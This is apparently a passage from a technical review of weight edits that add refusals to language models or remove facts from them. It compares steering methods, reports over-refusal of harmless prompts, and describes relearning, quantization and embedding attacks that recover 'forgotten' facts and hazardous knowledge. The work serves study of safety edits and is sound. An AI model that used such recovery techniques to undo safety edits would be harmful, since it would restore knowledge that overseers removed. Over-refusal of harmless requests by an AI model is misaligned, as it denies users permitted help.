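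The average gap is much smaller. The table covers 29 of the 30 combinations of model and category. It omits hate speech in Gemma-3-12B, where the masked edit refused 92.8% of harmful prompts and the unmasked edit refused 79.4%.

| Models | Harmful prompts refused, no mask | Harmful prompts refused, mask | Harmless prompts refused, no mask | Harmless prompts refused, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (15 combinations) | 57.7% | 56.3% | 7.5% | 7.3% |
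| Gemma (14 combinations) | 63.0% | 67.0% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| All 29 | 60.2% | 61.5% | 7.2% | 6.6% |

The mask made almost no difference on average in the Llama models and helped somewhat in the Gemma models. Among the 29 combinations, the masked edit was better on both measures in eight and better on neither in three. It refused fewer prompts of both kinds in nine combinations and more of both in the other nine. Ranking the edits in those 18 cases would require knowing how each behaves at other strengths.

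The first version of the paper reported a much wider gap between C-ΔΘ and a baseline that could change weights throughout the model. For crime prompts in Llama-3.2-1B, C-ΔΘ did better on both counts, refusing 78.2% of harmful and 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 69.0% and 12.8% for the baseline. For health prompts in Llama-3.2-3B, it refused far fewer harmless prompts (3.4% against 28.8%) but also far fewer harmful ones (34.4% against 64%). Against the newer baseline, C-ΔΘ has a smaller advantage on crime prompts, refusing 84.6% of harmful and 6.6% of harmless ones, compared with 84.0% and 10.2%. On health prompts it now does worse on both counts, refusing fewer harmful prompts (24.2% against 32.8%) and more harmless ones (8.4% against 3.2%).

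Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the mask, but the two edits differ in other ways. The masked edit trains the selected weights directly, for 8 passes over the data. The baseline uses LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to each matrix, for 25 passes over about 4,000 examples, although elsewhere the paper describes the two training sets as equal in size. Longer training on more examples could make the baseline's weight change less selective, and the low-rank form could also matter.

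The results also vary a lot for the same method. In the main comparison, Llama-3.2-3B edited with C-ΔΘ to refuse crime prompts refused 67.0% of harmful and 10.8% of harmless prompts. In a separate experiment on combining edits, the same model with a C-ΔΘ edit for the same category refused 81.2% and 1.4%. A different edit strength is unlikely to explain this, because raising the strength usually increases both rates. The difference is larger than most of the gaps between the masked and unmasked edits, and every result comes from a single random seed. The paper also lists two conflicting sets of strengths for the main results, such as 3.0 and 0.7 for crime in Llama-3.1-8B, which makes those results hard to reproduce.

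Run-time steering did worse in most cases. Adding a refusal direction to every prompt made the models refuse 22.2–68.0% of harmless prompts. A conditional version adds the direction only when the prompt resembles harmful ones. It did about as well as C-ΔΘ for crime in Llama-3.1-8B, refusing 81.8% of harmful and 1.8% of harmless prompts. It did much worse in Gemma-3-4B, where it refused 78.4% of harmful and 19.4% of harmless prompts.

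### Precision or a milder edit

Testing at several edit strengths can show whether the restricted edit is more precise or merely milder. Kasliwal and colleagues ran such a test on Gemma-3-4B with contrastive weight steering in all the linear layers, including those in the attention blocks. Each cell below gives the share of harmful prompts refused, followed by the share of harmless prompts refused.

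| Category | Unrestricted, strength 1.0 | Unrestricted, strength 1.5 | C-ΔΘ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 83.6% / 2.2% | 96.0% / 7.8% | 90.8% / 2.8% |
| Hate | 86.4% / 1.0% | 92.4% / 1.4% | 91.0% / 1.2% |
| Health | 47.2% / 4.2% | 89.0% / 40.2% | 52.2% / 9.6% |
| Legal | 23.8% / 3.2% | 81.8% / 34.4% | 36.8% / 11.2% |
| Sexual | 83.0% / 3.6% | 99.0% / 32.2% | 74.2% / 3.2% |

Kasliwal and colleagues directly compare C-ΔΘ with the unrestricted edit at strength 1.5. At that strength, the unrestricted edit looks far less selective. After the health edit, the model wrongly refuses 40.2% of harmless prompts, against 9.6% with C-ΔΘ. But it also refuses 89.0% of harmful prompts, against 52.2%. With the unrestricted edit at strength 1.0, the model refuses nearly as many harmful prompts as with C-ΔΘ and less than half as many harmless ones.

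They argue that the side effects rise so steeply between these two strengths that no setting of the unrestricted edit matches C-ΔΘ on health, legal and sexual prompts, but they tested no strengths in between. If both refusal rates rise roughly in a straight line between the two strengths, the unrestricted edit would match C-ΔΘ's refusal rate on harmful health prompts while refusing about 8.5% of harmless prompts, slightly fewer than C-ΔΘ. By the same estimate, the unrestricted edit would refuse 10.2% of harmless prompts for the legal category, compared with 11.2% for C-ΔΘ, and 2.9% for the sexual category, compared with 3.2%. The two methods would be about equal for hate speech. C-ΔΘ has a clear advantage only for crime, where it refuses 2.8% of harmless prompts, compared with an estimated 5.5% for the unrestricted edit.

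In this model, then, most of the apparent gain over unrestricted steering comes from using a milder edit. The steep rise is still a disadvantage, because a slightly wrong strength could make the model refuse many harmless requests. But searching strengths more finely could reduce that risk, with no need to find a circuit.

Combining two edits has a similar effect. Kasliwal and colleagues average the weight changes for two categories, so a component covered by only one mask gets half its original change. Gemma-3-4B refused about 6% of harmless prompts with separate edits for sexual content and health, and 1.6% with the combined edit. Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that combining the edits makes them more selective. But refusals of harmful health prompts also fell, from 53.0% to 39.6%, and refusals of sexual prompts fell from 88.2% to 82.2%. Halving each edit would probably reduce refusals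 of both harmless and harmful prompts.

### Training the lowest-scoring components

The unmasked baseline also differs from C-ΔΘ in its training, so a better control changes only the mask. Kasliwal and colleagues ran this control on two models by repeating the procedure on the lowest-scoring components, with the same number of components, strength and training.

Editing the top components made Llama-3.1-8B refuse 20 percentage points more harmful prompts on average than editing the bottom components. In Gemma-3-4B, the average difference was under 4 points, and for health, editing the bottom components led to more refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. In six of the ten comparisons, however, editing the top components led to more refusals of both, so that edit may simply have had a larger overall effect, even though the two edits were equally strong.

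Three comparisons avoid this problem because both edits made the model refuse exactly the same share of harmless prompts. For crime in Gemma-3-4B, the model refused 90.8% of harmful prompts when the top-ranked components were edited and 79.8% when the bottom-ranked ones were. The figures were 74.2% and 70.6% for sexual content in the same model, and 83.6% and 74.6% for hate speech in Llama-3.1-8B. These results are the paper's clearest evidence that choosing components by gradient improves precision, but the gain over the bottom-ranked components is only 4 to 11 points.

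Training the bottom components was also surprisingly effective. In Gemma-3-4B, it raised refusals of sexual prompts from 8.0% to 70.6%. Fine-tuning can evidently teach refusal through components that the gradient ranks as least relevant to it, so success after masked training doesn't show that the selected components produced refusals in the original model. Training may have given them a new role, whereas orthogonalization can only remove or rescale what a component already writes.

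Kasliwal and colleagues didn't test a random mask of equal size, which would show how much better the top components are than an arbitrary choice. The lowest-scoring components are a poor substitute because they probably come from different layers. Editing the middle layers could work less well than editing the early and last layers, regardless of which components the edit changes.

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the earlier work, compared a different edit with random controls from the same layers. The edit selected rows by contrasting harmful with harmless prompts and set them to zero, with no fine-tuning. This made models refuse hate and crime prompts while keeping refusals of harmless prompts low and the text fluent. Zeroing random rows in the same layers did not achieve this, so the choice of rows matters beyond the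 choice of layers, at least for this edit.

Different attribution methods reached the same result through largely separate sets of rows. Several sets of components are therefore sufficient for refusal, and finding one doesn't identify a unique mechanism. Eswar and colleagues also found that methods with very stable rankings could be among the worst at finding causally important rows, so a stable ranking isn't necessarily correct.

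### Unfamiliar prompts and other abilities

C-ΔΘ also increased refusals on benchmarks it wasn't trained on, so the edits didn't depend on the exact format of the training prompts. SORRY-Bench contains 440 harmful requests in 44 categories. Llama-3.1-8B refused 75.0% of them before editing and 88.4–96.4% afterwards, depending on the category of the edit. Gemma-3-4B's refusal rate rose from 54.5% to 77.0–87.0%. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise harmful requests, Llama's rate rose from 32.0% to 53.4–92.4% and Gemma's from 0% to 33.0–88.6%.

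The edits were much less specific to their categories. In Gemma-3-4B, the crime edit raised refusals on a SORRY-Bench subset of legal requests and related topics from 30% to 95%, while the legal edit raised them only to 75%. On the health subset, the edits for crime, hate and sexual content each raised refusals more than the health edit did, although that subset has only ten prompts. These results are hard to explain if each category has a separate circuit, and they are consistent with the large overlap between the masks.

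These benchmarks count every refusal as a success, so a model that had learned to refuse any unusual request would score well. The harmless prompts in the main test, such as "Write three adjectives that describe a day", are too ordinary to rule this out. A better test would use harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking how to kill a computer process.

Some of the supposedly harmful prompts are also innocent. The examples for health and legal opinions include "Write three words on feeling unwell today" and "Write three terms defining a court verdict". Refusing these may follow the dataset's rule for its categories, but most users would consider it a mistake. That may be why the unedited models rarely refused such prompts, and it makes the scores for these two categories a doubtful measure of safety.

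The edits had little effect on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. In the two models with the most detailed results, accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of the original on MMLU and within 2.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The edit for sexual content caused the largest loss, lowering Llama-3.1-8B's score from 73.9% to 65.4% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about the form of its answer.

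One result suggests that the edits can also change how a model refuses. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the crime edit in Gemma-3-12B lowered the share of answers with standard refusal phrases from 97.1% to 40.2%. A second judge, which checks for unsafe content, rated 100% of the answers safe. The edited model may have refused in other words or written something neither a normal refusal nor a harmful answer.

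Kasliwal and colleagues tested only the original models and C-ΔΘ on unfamiliar prompts and other abilities. They didn't run these tests on the unmasked edits, so we can't tell whether the mask protected the models' abilities or changed how likely the refusals were to carry over to new prompts.

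## Removing facts: edits placed by output attribution and edits placed where facts are looked up

An edit's fragility is easier to test on facts than on refusals because a fact has one right answer. An experimenter can ask for that answer in several formats, look for it in the activations, or retrain the model briefly and check whether the answer returns.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (October 2024; ICML 2025), Guo, Syed and colleagues removed facts from three models by editing different parts of each. When they chose components by their effect on the output, the facts disappeared in the original format but often survived in other formats and returned after a little retraining. Edits to the layers that first retrieve the facts were more robust to new formats and retraining. This group is different from Guo, Li and Chen, who proved the theorem about discovery scores.

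### Lookup and extraction

Earlier research divided factual recall into two stages. For the prompt "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of", early MLP layers add information about the athlete, including his sport, to the residual stream at the tokens of his name in the lookup stage. In the extraction stage, later attention heads carry the sport to the last token, and later heads and MLPs turn it into a prediction of "golf".

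Some of the evidence for these stages comes from causal tracing, a form of activation patching that *KUDA* (2026) describes in three runs. The first run stores the activations and the probability of the right answer. The second adds noise to the prompt's token embeddings, so that the model no longer gets the answer right. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one component's activation from the first. The component's score is the probability it brings back:

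$$\text{score}(c) = P_{\text{noisy},\,c\ \text{restored}}(\text{answer}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{answer})$$

If noise lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring one MLP layer raises it to 0.5, that layer scores 0.4.

Guo and colleagues use "output tracing" to mean both causal tracing and its gradient approximation, attribution patching, because both score a component only by its effect on the output. To find where sports facts are looked up, they instead trained probes to read an athlete's sport from each layer and chose the MLPs in the layers where probe accuracy rose quickly. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

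The method doesn't work for CounterFact, a collection of varied facts whose answers don't fall into a few classes, so for this dataset they used path patching, which corrupts a single connection between two components. They first found the heads and MLPs that act directly on the logits, which they took to be the extraction stage. They then chose the MLPs with the largest effect on the answer through those components.

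The edit fine-tuned only the chosen components. It combined a loss on the facts to change with losses on other facts and on ordinary text, which were meant to limit side effects. The output-traced, lookup and random selections all contained the same number of weights.

### The same facts in another format

In one experiment, Guo and colleagues tried to make a model forget which athletes play basketball. The table shows the model's accuracy in the training format, on athletes from other sports, on multiple-choice questions about the basketball players, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

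| Components edited | Basketball players | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Lookup stage | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
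| All components | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

After the edit chosen by attribution patching, the model still picked the right sport for 76.7% of the basketball players when it saw a list of options, even though the edit scored perfectly in the first two columns. The edits to the lookup stage, to all MLPs and to all components made the model forget just as much in the original format, and the forgetting carried over far better to multiple choice. The edit chosen by causal tracing caused less forgetting in the original format, which explains part of its high multiple-choice score, and the random edit caused hardly any.

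The lookup edit was also slightly more precise than the edit to all components, scoring 1.8 points higher on MMLU and 1.0 higher on other athletes. Its lead on multiple choice is harder to interpret. The questions offered four sports, so a model guessing at random would be right about 25% of the time. A score of 11.0% suggests the model was avoiding the answer "basketball", which it could do without having lost the fact.

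A harder task was to replace the sports of 16 or 64 randomly chosen athletes with wrong ones. Only the lookup edit carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions, where it beat the other placements by more than 40% in giving the new answer. Most placements did about equally well when the task was to change the sport of every player of one sport to golf. That task may need only a single rule, such as "say golf instead of basketball", which a model could apply at either stage.

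On CounterFact, the lookup edit carried over best to multiple-choice questions. It also did best on paraphrased prompts, except when Guo and colleagues edited the facts in four batches, where editing random components worked better. When they set selected weights to zero instead of fine-tuning them, they found no significant differences on paraphrases or on similar facts that should have stayed the same.

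### Relearning and traces in the activations

In a relearning test, researchers retrain an edited model on some of the forgotten facts and check whether it recovers the others. Guo and colleagues split the athletes whose facts had been edited into two halves, fine-tuned the model for 20 steps on the correct sports of one half, and tested it on the other. The retraining data contain nothing about the second half, so if the model gets those athletes right again, the information was probably still in its weights.

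After edits placed by causal tracing, the model recovered as much as 63% of the half of the facts it was not retrained on, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. If these figures are plain accuracies, 20% is below the 33% expected from guessing among three sports, so the model was still mostly giving the false answers it had learned.

The comparison with untargeted editing is much closer. Guo and colleagues describe edits to all components, all MLPs, random components and random MLPs as "competitive" with the lookup edit. The relearning test therefore shows that placing edits by causal tracing made them fragile, but it is weaker evidence that placing them at the lookup stage made them sturdier than untargeted edits. Results on the other tasks don't settle the question. On CounterFact, no more than 7% returned after any edit. When the edit had covered a whole sport, everything returned,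 as expected, because half the players are enough to teach the model that the rest play the same sport.

Guo and colleagues also trained probes on the unedited athletes and applied them to the edited ones. After output-traced edits, the probes still identified the true sport in early layers with almost 100% accuracy. They identified it least often after lookup edits. Part of this contrast follows from the architecture, because changing a late layer can't alter the activations of earlier layers. An edit that mostly changes late layers therefore leaves the early traces in place. The lookup layers were also chosen with probes, which favours them in a test that uses probes. In Gemma-2-9B, editing all components, all MLPs or random MLPs worked about as well as the lookup edit.

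Another attack appended a sequence of embeddings to the prompt, again trained on half of the forgotten facts. It mostly failed, whichever components had been edited. On Gemma-2-9B, however, it recovered over 60% of the athletes' sports after edits placed by output attribution, and under 40% after edits to the lookup stage, to all MLPs, or to all components.

An earlier workshop version, *Robust Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* (2024), reports that automated selection led to edits that changed the fewest weights and were much less robust than the others.

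### Why a correct score can pick the wrong stage

Guo and colleagues argue that scoring components by their effect on the output tends to select those that express a fact rather than those that retrieve it. Editing the selected components leaves the stored fact intact, so a prompt in another format can still elicit it through other components.

A small constructed example shows how this can happen even when every score is exact. Six early MLPs each add 0.5 towards "basketball" to the stream. One head, with strength $e_1$, carries the total to the output when the prompt is a sentence to complete. Another, with strength $e_2$, does so when the prompt is a multiple-choice question:

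$$m_1 = e_1(l_1 + \dots + l_6), \qquad m_2 = e_2(l_1 + \dots + l_6)$$

With $e_1 = e_2 = 1$, the outputs $m_1$ and $m_2$ are both 3. Scoring components on sentences ranks the first head highest, because removing it lowers $m_1$ from 3 to zero, while removing one MLP lowers $m_1$ by 0.5. But removing the head leaves $m_2$ at 3, whereas removing all six MLP contributions brings both outputs to zero.

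The example also explains relearning. If many facts pass through the first head, retraining on half of them repairs the head for the other half too. The MLPs' contributions are more specific to each athlete, so restoring them for one athlete does less to recover facts about another.

The measurements fit this explanation only loosely. On CounterFact, attribution patching selected 60% of the weights in the extraction MLPs and 9% of those in the lookup MLPs. But causal tracing selected 30% and 36%, so its selection wasn't confined to extraction. When Guo and colleagues trained masks that zeroed about 6 million weights, the mask restricted to the attribution-patching selection removed 0.14% of the extraction MLPs' weights and 0.12% of the lookup MLPs'. That is a small difference to explain such different results, though the number of weights removed is a crude measure of how much an edit changes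 a mechanism.

The two approaches are more alike than the term "output tracing" suggests. On CounterFact, path patching scored the lookup MLPs by the part of their effect on the output that passes through the extraction components. Both approaches are therefore causal, and they differ in which point in the chain they edit. The edge scores described earlier could approximate the path-patching scores with gradients.

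The choice of token position may matter as much. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, causal tracing itself shows early MLP layers processing a fact at the subject's tokens. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that gradient attribution ranked locations in nearly the same order as causal tracing (correlations of 0.90 and 0.98 in two models). At the subject's last token, attribution was concentrated in early to middle layers. In Guo and colleagues' models, by contrast, attribution patching favoured late MLPs. Someone editing a model might find the lookup stage with gradients alone by keeping the scores for each position separate and looking only at the subject.

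Selecting the components partly by hand adds some uncertainty. The sports layers came from probes, which show where information becomes readable but not which component put it there. Guo and colleagues also found attention heads after layer 2 that affected how the model represented the sport, but left them out because earlier work had attributed lookup mainly to MLPs. The edit may have worked because it changed early layers in general. Editing random MLPs also gave good relearning results, which is consistent with that explanation.

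### Facts planted in known weights

Later studies confirm that a fact can survive an edit that appears to remove it, but they disagree on whether removing the fact requires changing the weights that store it. Two of the studies choose which weights will store the facts before the model learns them, so they don't have to find those weights afterward.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) taught a model the facts to be forgotten, drawn from the TOFU set of questions about fictitious authors, while updating only a random 10% of its MLP neurons' output vectors. They then tried to remove the facts by editing either the same vectors or a different 10%. To avoid favoring milder edits, they blended the edited and original weights in varying proportions and plotted a curve of forgetting against retention for each edit. Across four unlearning methods and two models,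 editing the vectors that stored the facts was never significantly better than editing the others (all $p > 0.3$). With one common method on Llama-3.1-8B, the area under the curve was 0.619 for the storage vectors and 0.625 for the others.

This contradicts the assumption that precise forgetting requires editing where a fact is stored. It doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues' results on fragility, because they too found little difference between placements in the original format. Lee and colleagues measured forgetting and retention, not relearning, and both of their sets of vectors came from all layers, so their experiment didn't compare lookup with extraction. *CLUE* (2025) also objects that datasets like TOFU require fine-tuning a model on the facts first, which may change the circuits for other tasks. For hazardous knowledge that models already had, *CLUE* found that methods that select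 weights preserved other abilities better than methods that don't.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) add a relearning test in *LACUNA*. They stored personal details of invented people in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, putting the details to be forgotten and the details to be kept in separate, randomly chosen weights. They measured localization as the probability that a randomly chosen storage weight gets a higher change score than a weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. Three existing methods scored between 0.50 and 0.52, including one that selects parts of the model by gradient and one that builds on causal tracing. An "oracle" edit, which could change only the true storage weights, scored about 0.91.

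Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the edited models on details of other people and asked each question about the removed details up to 200 times. For email addresses, the oracle edit leaked the details of the fewest people. For phone and driver's licence numbers, it was no more resistant than SimNPO, which can change any weight and scored only 0.51–0.52 on localization, so accurate placement isn't necessary for resisting this attack.

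SimNPO had much greater side effects in the larger model, where it lowered MMLU accuracy by 25 to 31 points, while the oracle edit changed it by between −1.5 and +0.7 points. A badly damaged model may leak little simply because it answers badly. The oracle edit was as resistant as SimNPO with far less damage, which supports precise placement.

The causal conclusion is less secure because the oracle edit also used a different training objective, and no control edit applied the same objective to an equal number of randomly chosen weights. The methods that leaked most had also sometimes removed less information to begin with. In the smaller model, 36.8% of the tokens in the email answers were still correct after the gradient-based selection, 63.2% after the method based on causal tracing, and 1.6% after the oracle edit. Running this relearning test on Lee and colleagues' matched pairs of edits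 would remove both problems.

The storage is also artificial, since *LACUNA* scatters each fact over individual weights in attention and MLP blocks, which ordinary training may not do. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) studies vectors that came to encode concepts during normal training. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors, but directly removing them erased the knowledge and made the models less susceptible to adversarial prompts. This supports Guo and colleagues' explanation without relying on planted facts.

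### Edits at other points in the chain

*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) comes closest to defending the use of output scores to place edits. Its method, MANSU, uses EAP-IG to choose ten MLP layers of Llama-3.1-8B and fine-tunes the model to forget hazardous biology. The ten layers range from 14 to 31 (the last layer), so none is among the early layers that Guo and colleagues edited.

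The test of whether the edit is fragile is quantization, which rounds weights to a few levels to save memory. Rounding can undo an edit whose changes are smaller than the gap between levels, so MANSU enlarges small changes until they reach the next level. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 76.3% to 43.0% after the edit and to 39.0% after quantization, while MMLU accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.3%. When the edit was applied to a random selection of the same size, biology accuracy fell only to 50.0% and MMLU accuracy fell to 47.0%.

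The chosen layers did better than the random ones in that control on both counts, although it used a single random selection. But NPO, an existing method that does not select layers, did almost as well, with 44.3% on biology, 42.3% after quantization and 56.3% on MMLU. Most of the extra forgetting under quantization came from the step that enlarges the changes. Without that step, quantization lowered accuracy by 0.8 points instead of 4.0.

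An edit that survives quantization may not survive retraining. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) compares several attacks on a model with 6 billion parameters. Quantization, adversarial prompts and examples in the prompt did not bring back the forgotten material, but relearning raised the model's score to 78.21, compared with 78.90 before unlearning. MANSU's results therefore don't rebut the relearning results for output-traced edits.

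Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, divide recall at a different point. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all the TOFU facts and another on all except those to be forgotten. The second copy on its own predicted 61% of the answer tokens for the omitted facts correctly. When they replaced its residual stream at the last token with the first copy's, it predicted every answer token correctly. The later layers can evidently read out an answer they were never trained on, so Kim and colleagues argue that an edit should stop the answer from forming and leave the readout intact.

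The transplant was certain to work at some layer, because copying the stream after the last layer copies the prediction itself. But the earliest layer from which it works differs widely between prompts, which is evidence against using one editing layer for all facts. *TULIP* estimates this layer for each prompt and trains only the layers up to it. In most settings, its models were harder than those of five other methods to distinguish from models that had never learned the facts. Kim and colleagues also report that the forgetting persisted under paraphrasing and quantization.

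The result only partly supports Guo and colleagues. The transplanted vector comes from the last token, after the attention heads have moved the fact there, so "formation" as Kim and colleagues use the term includes much of the extraction stage. Their experiment is evidence against editing the final readout, but not evidence for editing the lookup layers in particular.

Causal tracing has also worked better when restricted to MLPs. In *Where Identity Lives* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, editing the MLP layers with the highest causal scores removed knowledge about people while preserving other knowledge. Editing middle-ranked layers removed too little, and editing random or bottom-ranked layers damaged knowledge the model should have kept. Attention blocks also scored high, but editing them removed almost nothing. A high causal score was therefore not enough to show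 that editing a component would remove knowledge, as Guo and colleagues had argued, but within the MLPs it did identify useful layers to edit. In Guo and colleagues' own relearning test, however, restricting causal tracing to MLPs had not prevented the facts from returning.

### What makes a forgotten fact return

Differences between the models may explain part of the disagreement. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested three algorithms on the same data and varied only the model. Under all three, unlearning had fewer side effects in models whose representations of different knowledge overlapped less. The same rule for placing edits could therefore look precise in one model and damaging in another. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats a fact's location as one consideration in choosing which weights to update, and allows that choice to change during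 unlearning.

A rival explanation is that relearning depends on which components of the model's internal representations an edit changes, rather than which stage of recall it targets. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) splits these representations into dominant components, along which they vary most, and minor ones. Existing methods mainly change the dominant components, and relearning easily reverses those changes. Changes to the minor components were more resistant, and less knowledge returned with a method that targets them. If this is right, an edit at the lookup stage could still be fragile if it mainly changed dominant components, and an edit elsewhere could last if it changed minor ones.

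Resistance to one kind of retraining may also not carry over to another. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) removes knowledge in successive portions, so that relearning one portion doesn't bring back the others. This made models more resistant to fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, but fine-tuning on running text was a stronger attack. Guo and colleagues' test used only 20 steps of fine-tuning on short facts, so the 20% that returned after lookup edits may understate what a stronger attack would recover.

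## Comparing chosen edits with randomly placed ones

Kasliwal and colleagues fine-tuned the components ranked last by gradient, and a Gemma model still learned to refuse. A successful edit is therefore evidence that the editor chose the right components only if the same kind of edit would have failed elsewhere. The simplest way to find out is to try it at random locations.

### The best possible edit at a location

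Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ran this comparison for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads each. They started from an earlier method, inference-time intervention (ITI). ITI trains a probe on each head's output and picks the 16 heads, out of 1,024, whose probes best separate true answers from false ones. While the model runs, ITI adds to each chosen head's output the mean difference between that head's outputs for true and false answers, scaled by how widely the activations vary in that direction. The questions came from TruthfulQA. The main score multiplies average truthfulness by average informativeness, so answers that are true but uninformative score poorly.

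With ITI's fixed vectors, the location seemed to matter a great deal. Wang and Veitch drew 16 random sets of 16 heads and steered them in the same way at various strengths. Steering the probe-chosen heads gave significantly higher scores ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect. But ITI uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the vectors. A head with a poor probe may also get a noisy vector, and the edit would then fail because of the vector, not the head.

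To separate the two explanations, Wang and Veitch looked for the best edit that each location allows. They arranged the data as pairs of a true answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$ to the same question $x$, and trained the model with IPO, a method for learning from preferences. For each pair, it minimises

$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

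where $\pi_0$ gives the original model's probabilities and $\pi$ the edited model's. With $\tau = 0.1$, the smallest of the values they used, the loss is zero when the true answer has become $e^5 \approx 148$ times more probable relative to the false one.

The training changes only the matrices through which the heads write to the residual stream. Let $z$ be the outputs of all the heads in a layer, stacked into one vector, and $W$ the layer's output matrix. After the edit, the attention block writes

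$$Wz + (a^\top z)\,Wb$$

The learned vector $b$ determines what the edit adds, and the learned vector $a$ determines how much it adds on a given input. Setting $b$ to zero everywhere except at the chosen heads restricts the edit to vectors that those heads could write.

Training without this restriction gave a nearly perfect balance of truth and information, far better than ITI. Training restricted to the 16 probe-chosen heads did about as well, but training restricted to 16 random heads was often just as effective, even though the same random sets had looked useless under ITI. The success of the probe-chosen heads is therefore not strong evidence that truthfulness resides in them. Wang and Veitch then trained 24 randomly drawn heads one at a time. Five matched the fully trained model, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy.

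The location made some difference, since 19 of the 24 single heads fell short. But even if a head responsible for truthfulness always passed this test, a pass would favour it over a random head by only about 5 to 1. At the observed rate of 5 passes in 24, roughly 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would pass, so the test can't single one out. The restriction also applies only to $b$, not to $a$, so an edit at one head can still respond to the outputs of all 32 heads in its layer, which may make a random head look more capable than it is.

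The result covers one behaviour in one model, and informativeness was the main check on side effects. Edits at different locations could do equally well on this measure and still differ in precision or fragility, as they did when Guo and colleagues removed facts and then asked for them in another format. Probe-chosen heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by comparing the probabilities of given answers instead of judging what the model writes.

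### Trained edits and fixed edits

Training can succeed at a random head by giving it a new role, whereas orthogonalization can't give a head a new role. In the two-number stream used earlier, the output measure is $m = 3h_1$. Suppose a head's output is $z = (0, 2)$ and its output matrix is the identity, so the head writes $(0, 2)$ and has no effect on $m$. Orthogonalizing the head against $d = (1, 0)$ changes nothing, because the head writes nothing along $d$. A trained edit with $a = (0, 0.5)$ and $b = (-1, 0)$ adds $(-1, 0)$ to what the head writes, so $m$ falls by 3 even though the head didn't affect it before.

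Wang and Veitch's result therefore weakens conclusions from fine-tuned edits more than those from fixed ones. In their single-head edits, training can adjust 4,096 numbers in $a$ and 128 in $b$. In orthogonalization, the direction and the head's weights determine the whole edit, apart from an optional scaling factor. If orthogonalizing the chosen components changes a behaviour and orthogonalizing random ones doesn't, the chosen ones were probably contributing to it. Zeroing weights is also a fixed edit, so it was informative that the models didn't start refusing when Eswar and colleagues zeroed random rows.

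Fixed edits can also mislead when they fail. ITI is a fixed edit, and its failure at random heads was weak evidence about what those heads could do. Similarly, a failed orthogonalization may mean only that the direction was wrong for that component.

The same edit also tends to change the chosen components more than random ones, because the chosen ones usually write more along $d$. A larger effect from editing the chosen heads therefore supports a causal claim about them, but doesn't show that editing them is more precise. To test precision, an experimenter could orthogonalize enough random heads to reach the same intended effect. Steer2Edit and SWEET both tend to make larger changes to components with higher alignment, so a random control for either method would also need to match the intended effect.

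### Repairing a model that reasons in circles

Random placement works better the more weights an edit can change. One example is a repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small Alibaba model that, when reasoning before answering, tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had largely fixed this fault by editing 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total. Accuracy on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

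Astra worked in Python, where it could read the weights and the model's answers to training problems. It ran the model 50 times and used no gradients. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, compared the edited weights with the originals and found that Astra had changed the output vectors of 64 MLP neurons in each of layers 15 and 19. In both layers the change has the form

$$W' = W - 6\,uu^\top W$$

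where $u$ is a direction of length one. This is weight orthogonalization with a scaling factor of 6, so it multiplies whatever the neurons write along $u$ by $-5$. Before the edit, the neurons wrote 40–56% more along $u$ in reasoning that looped than in reasoning that finished, so Astra had at least found a direction that accompanies the fault. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) includes a warning that applies here, which is that a successful edit may come from search and not from understanding.

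The blog post didn't compare Astra's choice with random placement, so Syed tested random placement with a different kind of edit. Syed fine-tuned small sets of weights on the model's own correct answers to training problems, choosing either the weights with the largest absolute gradients, summed over many batches, or the same number of weights at random. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, averaged over two samples. The unedited model scored 15.4%.

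| Weights trained | Chosen by gradient | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39.0% | Not tested |
| 1,398 | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| 4,096 (four whole columns) | 44.9% | 20.5% |
| 139,750 | 45.5% | 43.4% |

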